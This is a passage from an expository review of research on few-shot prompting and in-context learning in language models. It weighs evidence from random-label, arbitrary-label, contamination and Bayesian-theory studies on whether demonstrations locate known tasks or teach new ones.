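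Part of the few-shot advantage in earlier evaluations came from the scoring program. Common test software for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, takes the last number in the output as the answer. Zero-shot models often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the program marked correct answers wrong. Models that had seen demonstrations copied their format, which the program could read. A demonstration helped even with its question and working blanked out, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring for every condition, in most cases eight demonstrations did about as well as none or worse, whichever of seven methods they used to choose the examples.

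With the corrected scoring, demonstrations still significantly improved the results of three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without demonstrations. The two older models are several times larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so whether a model needs examples on these problems depends more on how well it was trained than on its parameter count.

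Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the demonstrations, but one of their results suggests a weaker conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without demonstrations, but many of its mistakes were different. It got 91 problems wrong under both conditions, 92 only without demonstrations, and 91 only with them. The demonstrations clearly affected its answers, even though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

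*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports F1 scores for five tuned models on sorting news articles into four topics. F1 combines the share of a topic's articles that the model finds with the share of the articles it assigns to that topic that actually belong to it. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | No demonstrations | One | Two | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
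| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |

The smallest Llama gained 34 points on a 100-point scale from a single example, while the 70-billion-parameter model lost 15. Because one score rose and the other fell, the smaller model benefited more however the scores are scaled, which is the reverse of the GPT-3 pattern. One labeled article cannot teach a model to tell four topics apart, so the small model must already have had most of that skill without showing it.

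The losses are harder to interpret. The study used only 200 articles and a single fixed set of demonstrations. With one, two or three demonstrations, at least one of the four topics has no example, which may have steered the models away from it. Dwivedi and Soni also found that their first scoring program misread longer answers and so understated the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, by as much as 206% according to their estimate. The figures in the table come from the corrected program.

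Other comparisons also show weaker models now gaining more. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a set of text-classification tests, four demonstrations typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3%, for example from 86.69 to 88.06 on the same news-sorting task. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, often improved by more than 10%, although its score fell on one question-classification test. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions, demonstrations added about 29 points for Llama 2 Chat 7B, 25 for Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for GPT-4o. They made little difference to the strongest models and lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by about 7 points. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since a model with a high zero-shot score has fewer points left to gain.

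Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, are the clearest case of demonstrations doing harm. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting their reasoning model "consistently degrades its performance", and they advise users to describe the problem directly and state the output format. They give no scores for this claim, but they rewrote the few-shot prompts of three standard benchmarks as zero-shot prompts before testing the model, because they thought the worked reasoning in the examples might hurt its performance. They kept three demonstrations on DROP, a reading test, and DeepSeek-R1 still scored higher than the other models in their comparison.

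Results from outside the company are mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets problems in absurd versions of everyday situations, a later release of DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem without demonstrations and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Most other models also lost accuracy with demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1 had no room to improve on its perfect score, so its drop shows that demonstrations can distract it, but not whether they could have taught it something.

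By contrast, in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the original model's score at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% to 91.29% with 30 demonstrations. That roughly triples the odds of a right answer, about as much as demonstrations did for the GPT-3 models on Natural Questions. Five-level ratings depend on where reviewers draw the line between levels such as three stars and four. Thirty rated reviews convey that line, which a short request does not do, however clear it is. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), GPT-4o improved from 52.17% to 73.52% with 16 examples on one set of questions about specialist images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B got worse.

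The few-shot advantage therefore persists where the examples contain information that the request leaves out, but it is small or negative where a capable model can tell from the request what to do. On several of these tests the 2020 pattern has reversed, and smaller or older models gain the most from examples.

### Did tuning clarify the request or teach the task?

A closing gap fits the elicitation view if tuning mainly taught models to understand requests, because then the models already had the ability and the zero-shot prompts were failing to bring it out. It is much weaker support if tuning taught the tasks themselves, because the zero-shot score would then have risen through new learning, and we could infer little from that about what demonstrations did for GPT-3 in 2020.

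FLAN provides some evidence that requests mattered. Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on the same tasks without instructions, giving the model either bare inputs and outputs or just the name of the dataset. Both versions did much worse on tasks left out of tuning. If training on many tasks had been the main benefit, removing the instructions should have hurt performance less. The comparison is imperfect because the version trained on bare inputs was tested with instructions, which it had not seen in tuning. FLAN also kept improving as more clusters of tasks were added to the tuning, which could mean a better grasp of instructions or more transferable skill.

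Much of the change in DeepSeek-R1 was in skill. Guo and colleagues trained a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by trial and error with automatic rewards for correct answers. During that training, its accuracy on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test rose from about 55% to about 90%. A model that solves half of the problems is already attempting the right task, so better task location can't explain the rise. Guo and colleagues describe the base model as having "substantial potential" for reasoning that the training unlocked. That is a kind of elicitation, but it works by changing the weights, so it is a different claim from the elicitation view's claim about demonstrations.

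Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation for their own results. They suspect that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that they have already learned what the demonstrations would show, much as an experienced student no longer needs worked examples. If so, the elicitation view describes today's models well on school mathematics because their developers trained them in the skill.

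Tuning may also have taught the model the test tasks directly. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) use that term for training data that contains solved examples of a task on which researchers later test the model "zero-shot". This is broader than leaked test questions, because any examples of the task count. Li and Flanigan studied twelve models, including five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 16 classification tasks and one that involved turning questions into database queries.

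Li and Flanigan compared datasets released before each model's training data was collected with datasets released afterwards. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot. The newer datasets might have been harder, so Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult. They also found no relation between a dataset's year of release and the performance of models trained specifically for that task.

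Li and Flanigan then asked the tuned models to produce training examples for each task. text-davinci-001 could do so for three of the 16 classification tasks, text-davinci-002 for seven, and text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 for thirteen each. Zero-shot scores rose along with these counts. This test is suggestive at best, because the examples did not have to match real ones, and a model that merely knows what an inference problem looks like could make one up. Their evidence from database queries is stronger. They counted how often a model exactly reproduced an item from the dataset, including table names that were not in the prompt, and this count correlated closely (0.88) with the model's accuracy on the task.

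Li and Flanigan doubt that instruction tuning in general explains GPT-3's improvement. Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A model that had become better at understanding requests should have improved on both. This is a good argument that the gains between these versions were specific to older tasks. But both versions could already follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the original tuning did to the base model. They also couldn't check the base model for contamination by asking it for examples, because it doesn't follow instructions.

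Li and Flanigan's most striking result concerns 51 pairings of a model with a dataset released after the model's training data, where they had also extracted no examples of the dataset from the model. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of the 51, with or without demonstrations. Taken at face value, this counts against the acquisition view more than the elicitation view, since models that could learn a new task from a few examples should have succeeded more often. But by the dates Li and Flanigan list, more than half of those pairings involve open models such as GPT-J and OPT, whose scores were close to the majority baseline even on older datasets. Such a model may fail to spot metaphors in news headlines from a 2023 dataset simply because the task is too hard for it.

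## Can better task location alone make the advantage grow?

Reynolds and McDonell argued that demonstrations help a model locate a task it already knows, but they did not explain how this works. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A model trained to predict text from many sources has to infer what kind of text it is reading, and they argued that the demonstrations in a prompt trigger the same process. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible explanation and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives.

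If models use demonstrations roughly this way, a larger model could gain more from them than a smaller one, without learning any new task.

### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie and colleagues treat each training document as if it were produced by picking a hidden "concept" from a large family and then generating words according to that concept. In short biographies, for example, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. The model predicts the next word better if it can infer the concept from the words so far.

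A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German / Mahatma Gandhi was Indian / Marie Curie was" allows the same inference. The model's prediction is a weighted average over concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The first factor, the prediction under a given concept, corresponds to task skill. The second factor, the weight of each concept, corresponds to task location. The weight starts as a prior probability, which reflects how common the concept was in training. Each demonstration then multiplies a concept's weight by the probability of that demonstration under the concept, so concepts that fit the demonstrations badly lose weight until one concept dominates.

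Prompts also contain misleading evidence, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the noise from these jumps, predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows. They measure this evidence as the average log ratio of a demonstration's probability under the right concept to its probability under a rival. Longer demonstrations carry more evidence.

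Some of the proof's assumptions are technical. The text must come from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each one. The separator between demonstrations must not strongly favour a wrong concept, and every prompt must be possible under the correct concept.

Two other assumptions matter more for the dispute. Xie and colleagues assume that the concept behind the prompt is one of those that generated the training text, so the theorem doesn't cover new tasks. They also assume that the model has fitted the training text perfectly, so model size plays no part in the theorem. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the theory leaves both unseen tasks and model scale to future work. The theorem therefore shows that task location alone can make demonstrations useful, but not that real models do nothing else.

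### Small models trained on five tasks

Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on an artificial dataset called GINC, with about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Models trained on it predicted the last token of a short sequence more accurately when the prompt contained more or longer demonstrations. The benefit disappeared when the training data came from a single concept or consisted of random transitions between tokens, and when a trained model received prompts from five new concepts.

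The table gives accuracy with 64 demonstrations on the version of the dataset with a 50-token vocabulary. The LSTM is an older type of network than the transformer, the type GPT-3 uses. The losses are for unseen text from the same source.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
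| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Among the transformers, few-shot accuracy grew with size even though every task in the prompts came from training. Accuracy can therefore grow with scale without task learning, at least in this artificial setting. Xie and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose between 12 and 16 layers with no change in loss, but that rise is small compared with the uncertainty in the two scores (about 7 and 3 points either way). The smallest network in the table, an LSTM, did best, perhaps because LSTMs resemble the process that generated the data.

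Undertraining partly explains the 4-layer model's much lower accuracy. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) point out that Xie's team trained every size for the same number of steps, which left the smaller models undertrained. When they gave each size the same amount of computation on their own version of GINC, the 4-layer model reached a loss of 1.333, almost the same as the 16-layer model's 1.330. The test with new concepts is also limited, because Xie and colleagues ran it only on a 4-layer model, while the acquisition view concerns what larger models can do.

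Arora and colleagues turned the theory into a curve that they could fit to measured results. After n demonstrations, the expected probability of the correct next example is

(r × a^(en+1) + q × b^(en+1)) / (r × a^(en) + q × b^(en))

Here a is the probability of a correct example under the right task, b is its probability under the other tasks, and r and q are the prior weights of the right task and the other tasks. The exponent e is an efficiency term that measures how much a model gets out of each demonstration. On GINC, the fitted priors were roughly equal across the five concepts, which matches how the data were generated. Efficiency rose with the length of the demonstrations, particularly in larger models. When fitted to only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian curve also gave the best predictions of the remaining results.

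However, curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the full results about equally well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. They imagine a drug trial in which a model has seen the results of 50 patients and predicts the next one. If the model is Bayesian and the order of the data is irrelevant, first inventing results for many more patients should not change its prediction on average, because invented patients carry no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some tests on simple artificial data, mainly when they generated long runs of data. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should.

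This is good evidence against the exact theory. The elicitation view requires only that demonstrations make the right known task more probable and the wrong ones less probable. But the violations are a reason to treat precise numbers from Bayes' rule, including those below, as illustrations.

### Skill multiplied by location

A small model shows how the few-shot advantage can grow without task learning. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not describe any real system. Suppose a language model answers correctly only if it has located the right task and then performs it correctly. Let s be its skill, the chance of a correct answer once it has the right task, and let P be the probability that it has located that task. Then

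score = s × P

If P₀ is the value of P for the zero-shot prompt and P_K is its value for a prompt with K demonstrations, the few-shot advantage is s × (P_K − P₀). Demonstrations change P but not s, so this model includes no learning of a task from the prompt.

| Skill s | P₀ | P_K | Zero-shot score | Few-shot score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 24% | 72% | 48 points |
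| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 68% | 72% | 4 points |

Only skill increases between the first and second rows, and the advantage grows eightfold. It also grows in log-odds, from about 1.2 to 2.1, so we can't tell from that scale whether anything new is happening. In the third row, the model can locate the task well without examples, and most of the advantage disappears. So the advantage can grow and then shrink as models improve, as it did for GPT-3 on TriviaQA, while the few-shot score never falls.

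When only skill changes, the ratio of the few-shot score to the zero-shot score stays the same, because s cancels out. On Natural Questions, the task on which GPT-3's few-shot advantage grew most steadily, the few-shot score was 2.7 times the zero-shot score in the smallest model and 2.0 times in the largest. If the ratio had stayed at 2.7, the largest model's advantage would have been about 25 points instead of 15. Growth in skill is therefore more than enough to account for the growing advantage. It is also a plausible cause, since the demonstrations were other factual questions and did not contain the answers the model had to give.

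Skill can't explain all of the GPT-3 results. On LAMBADA, demonstrations hurt the small models and helped the large ones, and no change in skill s can turn a loss into a gain. Either task location or learning must have improved.

### Sharper location

Task location can improve because a model gets more evidence from each demonstration. Suppose each demonstration is L times as probable under the right task as under all the alternatives combined. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the right task after K demonstrations are the starting odds multiplied by L^K. With a prior of 0.01, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the probability of the right task changes as follows.

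| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| L = 4 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

If both models have a skill of 0.5, eight demonstrations raise the first model's score by about 10 points and the second's by 49. With 16 demonstrations the first model gains 43 points, so extra demonstrations can make up for weaker use of each one.

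Models that are better at a task probably also locate it more sharply. A model that is good at French assigns "sea otter => loutre de mer" a much higher probability as a translation than as anything else. To a model with hardly any French, the pair is just an English phrase followed by some foreign words. The pair is therefore stronger evidence of the translation task for the first model, so learning more French in training should raise both s and L.

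Demonstrations can also lead a model to the wrong task. In Lin and Lee (2024), *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, GPT-3.5 receives an English question about the colour of apples, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of bananas. The model answers in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the second question. Lin and Lee suggest that something similar explains why one demonstration lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA while several raised it. A single example can make a wrong but familiar task look likely, and further examples correct the mistake.

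A defender of the acquisition view could reply that a higher L is simply a better ability to learn from examples. But the dispute is over whether the model already had the rule that the demonstrations illustrate, and Bayesian inference alone doesn't settle that.

Lin and Lee show why with a mathematical model in which one process does both task location and task learning. Their tasks are linear functions, which multiply the inputs by a set of coefficients. In training, the coefficients fall into clusters, each representing a family of related tasks. A few demonstrations mainly change the weights of the clusters, which is task location. Many demonstrations move the centres of the clusters towards the demonstrated function, even if training never included it, which is task learning. Their ideal learner follows Bayes' rule throughout and shifts from location to learning as the demonstrations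 accumulate. Real language tasks are much messier than linear functions, as Lin and Lee acknowledge, but the model shows that a Bayesian account is also compatible with the acquisition view.

### What does the fiftieth example add?

If demonstrations only locate a task, a few should be enough. That looks wrong for arithmetic, where Brown and colleagues used 50. The blogger Nostalgebraist guessed that they were separating "knowing how to do it" from "knowing we are doing it right now", which is close to the distinction between skill and location. Training would supply the first and the examples the second, but fifty examples are far too many for that. Nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth sum could convey that the first 49 had not, and whether it was there to exclude "Trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time".

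The illustration supports the objection. Suppose a model can add perfectly, and the alternatives to addition could give any total from 0 to 198 with equal probability. One correct sum of two-digit numbers is 199 times as probable under addition as under the alternatives. Even if the prior probability of addition is only 0.01, it rises to 0.67 after one demonstration and 0.998 after two, so later examples can barely raise it further.

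One reply is that the examples teach the format, for instance that the answer is a bare number. This explains why the first few demonstrations help, and it fits the earlier finding that some GPT-3 models added better after one example than after fifty. It doesn't explain why a fiftieth example would help, but Brown and colleagues published arithmetic scores only for zero, one and fifty demonstrations, so we don't know whether the later examples helped at all. The largest model gained 15 points on three-digit addition between one example and fifty, and most of that gain could have come from the second and third examples.

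Residual doubt about the source's accuracy is another possible reason. Web pages contain wrong sums, so a long list of correct ones is evidence that the source is careful, but ruling out a nearly perfect source takes many examples. A source that errs once in fifty has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, of getting fifty sums in a row right, so such a run favours a perfect source by a factor of only 2.7. Fifty examples would not rule out Nostalgebraist's joke system either. But doubt about whether the source is perfect or nearly perfect can lower a model's accuracy by about two points at most, since the nearly perfect source is right 98% of the time.

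A real model could remain more uncertain about the task if it got much less evidence from each sum than the ideal model does, perhaps because a list of unrelated sums is unusual text. With L = 1.1 and a prior of 0.01, the fiftieth demonstration would still raise the probability of the right task from 0.52 to 0.54. But a model that adds well is unlikely to get so little evidence from each sum.

The remaining possibility is that the model learns something from the examples. A jump in scores between the zero-shot and few-shot conditions doesn't establish this, even with fixed weights, because in the illustration the score jumps by 48 points with fixed weights and no learning. One commenter on the post was therefore wrong to infer from such a jump that learning was almost certain and that the model had general reasoning abilities.

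Lin and Lee have better evidence that a model can do more than locate a task it has already learned. They gave GPT-4 demonstrations of an altered version of addition, "biased +", and counted how often its answers matched the ordinary sum and how often they matched the altered rule. The table gives these match rates, converted from their error rates.

| Demonstrations of the altered rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
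|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Answers matching the altered rule | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

The first two demonstrations made GPT-4 more likely to add normally, although neither showed normal addition. The model seems to have located a familiar task that resembled the examples. After four to eight demonstrations, it increasingly followed the altered rule, so later examples can matter when they contradict what the model would otherwise predict. GPT-4 may have built the altered rule from parts it already knew. The result comes from one model much newer than GPT-3, so it doesn't show whether this ability grew with size, and it doesn't suggest that GPT-3 learned anything from the fiftieth ordinary sum.

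### Predictions that separate the views

A growing advantage fits both views, so the evidence has to come from tests in which they predict different results.

One such test is a better zero-shot prompt. If demonstrations only locate the task, a clear request should raise P₀ towards P_K and remove most of the few-shot advantage at every model size. If the model learns the task from the demonstrations, a request that only names the task should leave the advantage in place. In the French translation experiment, the published scores show that a better prompt removed about half to two-thirds of it. Lampinen and colleagues also note that descriptions alone sometimes do nearly as well as few-shot prompts. Removing the advantage is stronger evidence than failing to remove it, because a researcher who fails may not have found the right wording.

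Meaningless labels remove some of the clues to the task. If the demonstrations mark positive reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", a model can't know from training which label goes with which feeling. On the strictest elicitation view it should do no better than guessing, so an advantage that grew with model size would suggest that larger models learn more from the demonstrations. But with two labels there is very little to learn, because a model that already separates positive from negative reviews only has to choose between two pairings, which is close to task location. Success would show that the model learned the pairing, but not whether it could learn to judge reviews.

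Rules absent from training are a harder test. If a task's prior probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero after any number of demonstrations, because zero times L^K is zero. A model that only locates known tasks must therefore fail at such a task. Nostalgebraist's made-up arithmetic would be a test of this kind, and a commenter suggested writing the invented operation as "@", as in "3@7=8", so that the model would not mistake it for an ordinary sum. Another commenter warned that many people would fail too, so failure would not prove a lack of general reasoning.

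It is hard to tell whether a rule is new to a model. In an experiment described in the Stanford AI Lab post, GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals, vegetables as sports and so on with almost perfect accuracy, though it almost certainly did not see this task in its training text. The post suggests that the model may have combined familiar operations, such as sorting things into categories and swapping the labels. Since some such combination could explain almost any success, defenders of the elicitation view have to say in advance which combinations count as already learned.

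Gains that continue after the task is clear would also count against pure location. In the illustration, once P is close to 1, further demonstrations can't raise the score, so the curve should flatten at the level of the model's skill. An experimenter could test this by stating the task plainly, confirming that the model's wrong answers are failed attempts at that task, and then adding demonstrations. If the score kept rising, the demonstrations would have to be improving the performance itself. If it rose more in larger models, that would be growth that the acquisition view predicts and better location cannot produce.

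## Do larger models learn from examples whose answers they cannot already know?

Demonstrations normally give correct answers, so a good few-shot score doesn't show whether the model learned from those answers or already knew them. Researchers have tried to separate the two possibilities by choosing the answers at random, replacing them with meaningless words, or generating them with a rule they invented.

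### Demonstrations with random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave the examples in the prompt random labels. In a prompt for judging financial news, a sentence about rising revenue might be labeled "negative" and one about a painful debt "positive". The test questions and their correct answers did not change. If the models had been learning the task from the labels, their scores should have fallen sharply.

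The team used six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large after extra training on prompts that contain demonstrations. The 26 datasets covered sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, question answering and similar tasks, all with a set of options to choose from, and each prompt had 16 demonstrations. The team computed predictions in two ways: the direct method compares how probable each label is after the input, and the channel method compares how probable the input is after each label. They tested the two largest models on only six datasets because of limited resources.

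Correct demonstrations raised most scores well above the zero-shot level. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most 5 points in nearly every model, including GPT-3. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. With either kind of label, scores rose little after the eighth demonstration, as we would expect if demonstrations mainly help the model locate a task. Labels that were always wrong did more damage in one case, lowering the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

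Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more than the labels' correctness. Min and colleagues changed them one at a time.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Labels drawn at random from the right set | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
| Random labels, and inputs from unrelated text | Usually a further 3 to 16 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | A further 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, little change with the channel method |
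| Only the inputs, or only the labels | About the same as with no demonstrations, or worse |

So the models used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text to expect, the available labels and the answer format. They seem to have already learned the link between a cheerful sentence and the word "positive" during training. Min and colleagues therefore agree with Reynolds and McDonell on task location, but they disagree that demonstrations are unnecessary, because they think demonstrations are the clearest and easiest way to specify a task.

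This is strong evidence for the elicitation view on classification tasks. If GPT-3's few-shot advantage on these tasks had come from learning which inputs go with which labels, random labels should have removed most of it.

However, random labels don't give the model a different rule to learn. When there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, so the demonstrations favour neither the usual pairing nor its reverse. Even a model that could learn from demonstrations would still be expected to use the pairing it learned in training. The models did not need correct labels on these tasks, but they may still have been able to learn from them.

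There were also exceptions to the averages, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset. Several small models using the direct method did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall. All 26 datasets had labels that made sense in English. Min and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may fail on a task if the model has not already learned how its inputs relate to its labels, but they did not test such a task.

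*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) also supports this view, proving that if a model's training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, the model can pick up one of those tasks efficiently from a prompt, more by identifying the task than by learning it. Like the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues, the proof assumes that the task was in the mixture, so it doesn't show how a model would handle a task that wasn't.

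### Recognition stays flat and learning grows

Most of the models in that experiment had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Pan and colleagues repeated it over a wider range of sizes and added a version that a model can't solve from its training alone.

| Version | Wording of the prompt | Labels in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Natural, such as "The sentiment is positive" | Correct |
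| Random | Natural | Drawn at random from the right set |
| Arbitrary | Minimal, with no hint of the task | Numbers, letters or symbols, one for each class |

The arbitrary version uses a new assignment of symbols to classes for every test question, because even "0" is associated more with "negative" in ordinary text. A model can only score above chance on this version by using the pairs in the prompt. A good score on the random version, by contrast, has to come from recognising the task and applying what the model learned about it in training.

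The experiments included four GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, four LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion, and six OPT models from 350 million to 66 billion. LLaMA and OPT are open base models from Meta. Each prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. The 16 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, topic, stance, and relations between sentences, such as paraphrase.

With random labels, scores were about the same at every size and with any number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5. This is evidence against the common claim that small models can't do in-context learning at all. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, describes in-context learning as not apparent in smaller models and seeming to emerge with scale.

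With arbitrary labels, the small models did badly and extra demonstrations hardly helped them. Scores rose steeply with model size, and in the large models they also rose with the number of demonstrations. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with arbitrary labels than with random ones. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their scores with correct labels, but the largest LLaMA did not match its score.

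The gap in scores between correct and random labels also widened as models grew. It was insignificant for small models with eight demonstrations and clear for large models with more demonstrations. Part of the few-shot score therefore depends on the answers in the demonstrations, and that part grew with model size. Neither better skill nor better task location directly predicts this growth, so it is the best support for the acquisition view in these experiments.

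Scores with random labels partly reflect task skill, and larger models are more skilled, so the scores should rise with model size, but they stay flat. The labels in the prompt may influence larger models more, so random labels could mislead them more and cancel out their greater skill. If so, Pan and colleagues were not measuring recognition alone in the large models, and recognition may have improved with size.

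They acknowledge a limitation in the other half of the result. A model might handle arbitrary labels by mapping the pattern in the prompt back to a concept from training, and they accept that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. The results by task type fit that possibility, since scores with arbitrary labels rose more steeply on sentiment than on inference between sentences, a harder judgement that smaller models had not mastered.

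### "Foo" and "bar" in five model families

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran a similar test on larger models at about the same time. They used five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (tuned to follow instructions) and Codex (for writing code), and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM (PaLM tuned to follow instructions). The PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, are the most useful for comparing sizes, because Google trained all three on the same data in the same way. OpenAI never published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models.

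The seven tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling subjective from objective sentences, sorting questions into six types, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging the tone of financial news, and detecting hate speech. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations per class. In the arbitrary-label version, "foo" and "bar" replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive". Another version flipped the labels, and only some of the larger models followed the flipped labels.

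Larger models did better with both ordinary and arbitrary labels, but switching from ordinary labels to "foo" and "bar" reduced the small models' performance more. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations. On some tasks, performance rose sharply with model size. With eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were around chance at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while PaLM-540B was well above it. The two smaller Codex models were at chance on both that task and detecting hate speech, while the largest scored above 80% on each.

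Many tasks showed no such threshold. Even small models beat guessing on film reviews, question types, subjectivity and financial tone. The smallest InstructGPT model scored 80% on film reviews with arbitrary labels, but it may have learned something narrow. Jerry Wei and colleagues took the demonstrations from one collection of film reviews and the test questions from another, still with arbitrary labels. The table shows the accuracy of four InstructGPT models in percent, from smallest to largest.

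| Demonstrations and test questions | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2, then Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, then SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The smallest model's accuracy fell to about chance even though both collections contain film reviews, so whatever it had learned did not transfer. The two largest models lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that they had connected "foo" and "bar" to sentiment itself.

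Instruction tuning also helped. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on arbitrary labels and nearly matched PaLM-62B, which is almost eight times as big. The tuning had included prompts with demonstrations, so a small model can acquire much of this ability through training, and PaLM-8B's weakness need not reflect a limit of its size.

The results for GPT-3 conflict. Pan and colleagues found that the 175-billion-parameter model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks its score fell more than that of any smaller GPT-3 model when arbitrary labels replaced ordinary ones, and they could not explain why. The two teams used different datasets and prompts, and arbitrary labels can easily match correct ones on a task where the score with correct labels is low. In the second study, GPT-3 did no better than chance on two of the tasks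 even with ordinary labels.

Jerry Wei and colleagues respond by counting GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one. That makes their claim about scale harder to test, since GPT-3 has almost three times as many parameters as PaLM-62B, which did much better than PaLM-8B on hate speech with arbitrary labels. It is therefore unclear whether the largest model in the family where the dispute began was better than the others at learning arbitrary labels.

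### How much is there to learn?

A model that can already judge reviews only has to learn from arbitrary labels whether "foo" means positive or negative. If both meanings are equally likely, that takes one bit of information. The six question types can be matched to six labels in 720 ways (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so learning the right matching takes about 9.5 bits. This is still tiny compared with the information needed to know how to sort questions into types.

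Learning the pairing is task learning by the strict definition, because the pairing is new, but it is far from acquiring a new skill.

Skill can even produce the size trend without any difference in learning. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, a model judges the sentiment of any review correctly with probability p. It applies this judgement to the demonstrations, picks the pairing of "foo" and "bar" that agrees with more of them, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. Then it uses that pairing to label the test review. If c is the chance that it picked the right pairing,

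accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The second term is there because a wrong judgement combined with a wrong pairing gives the right label.

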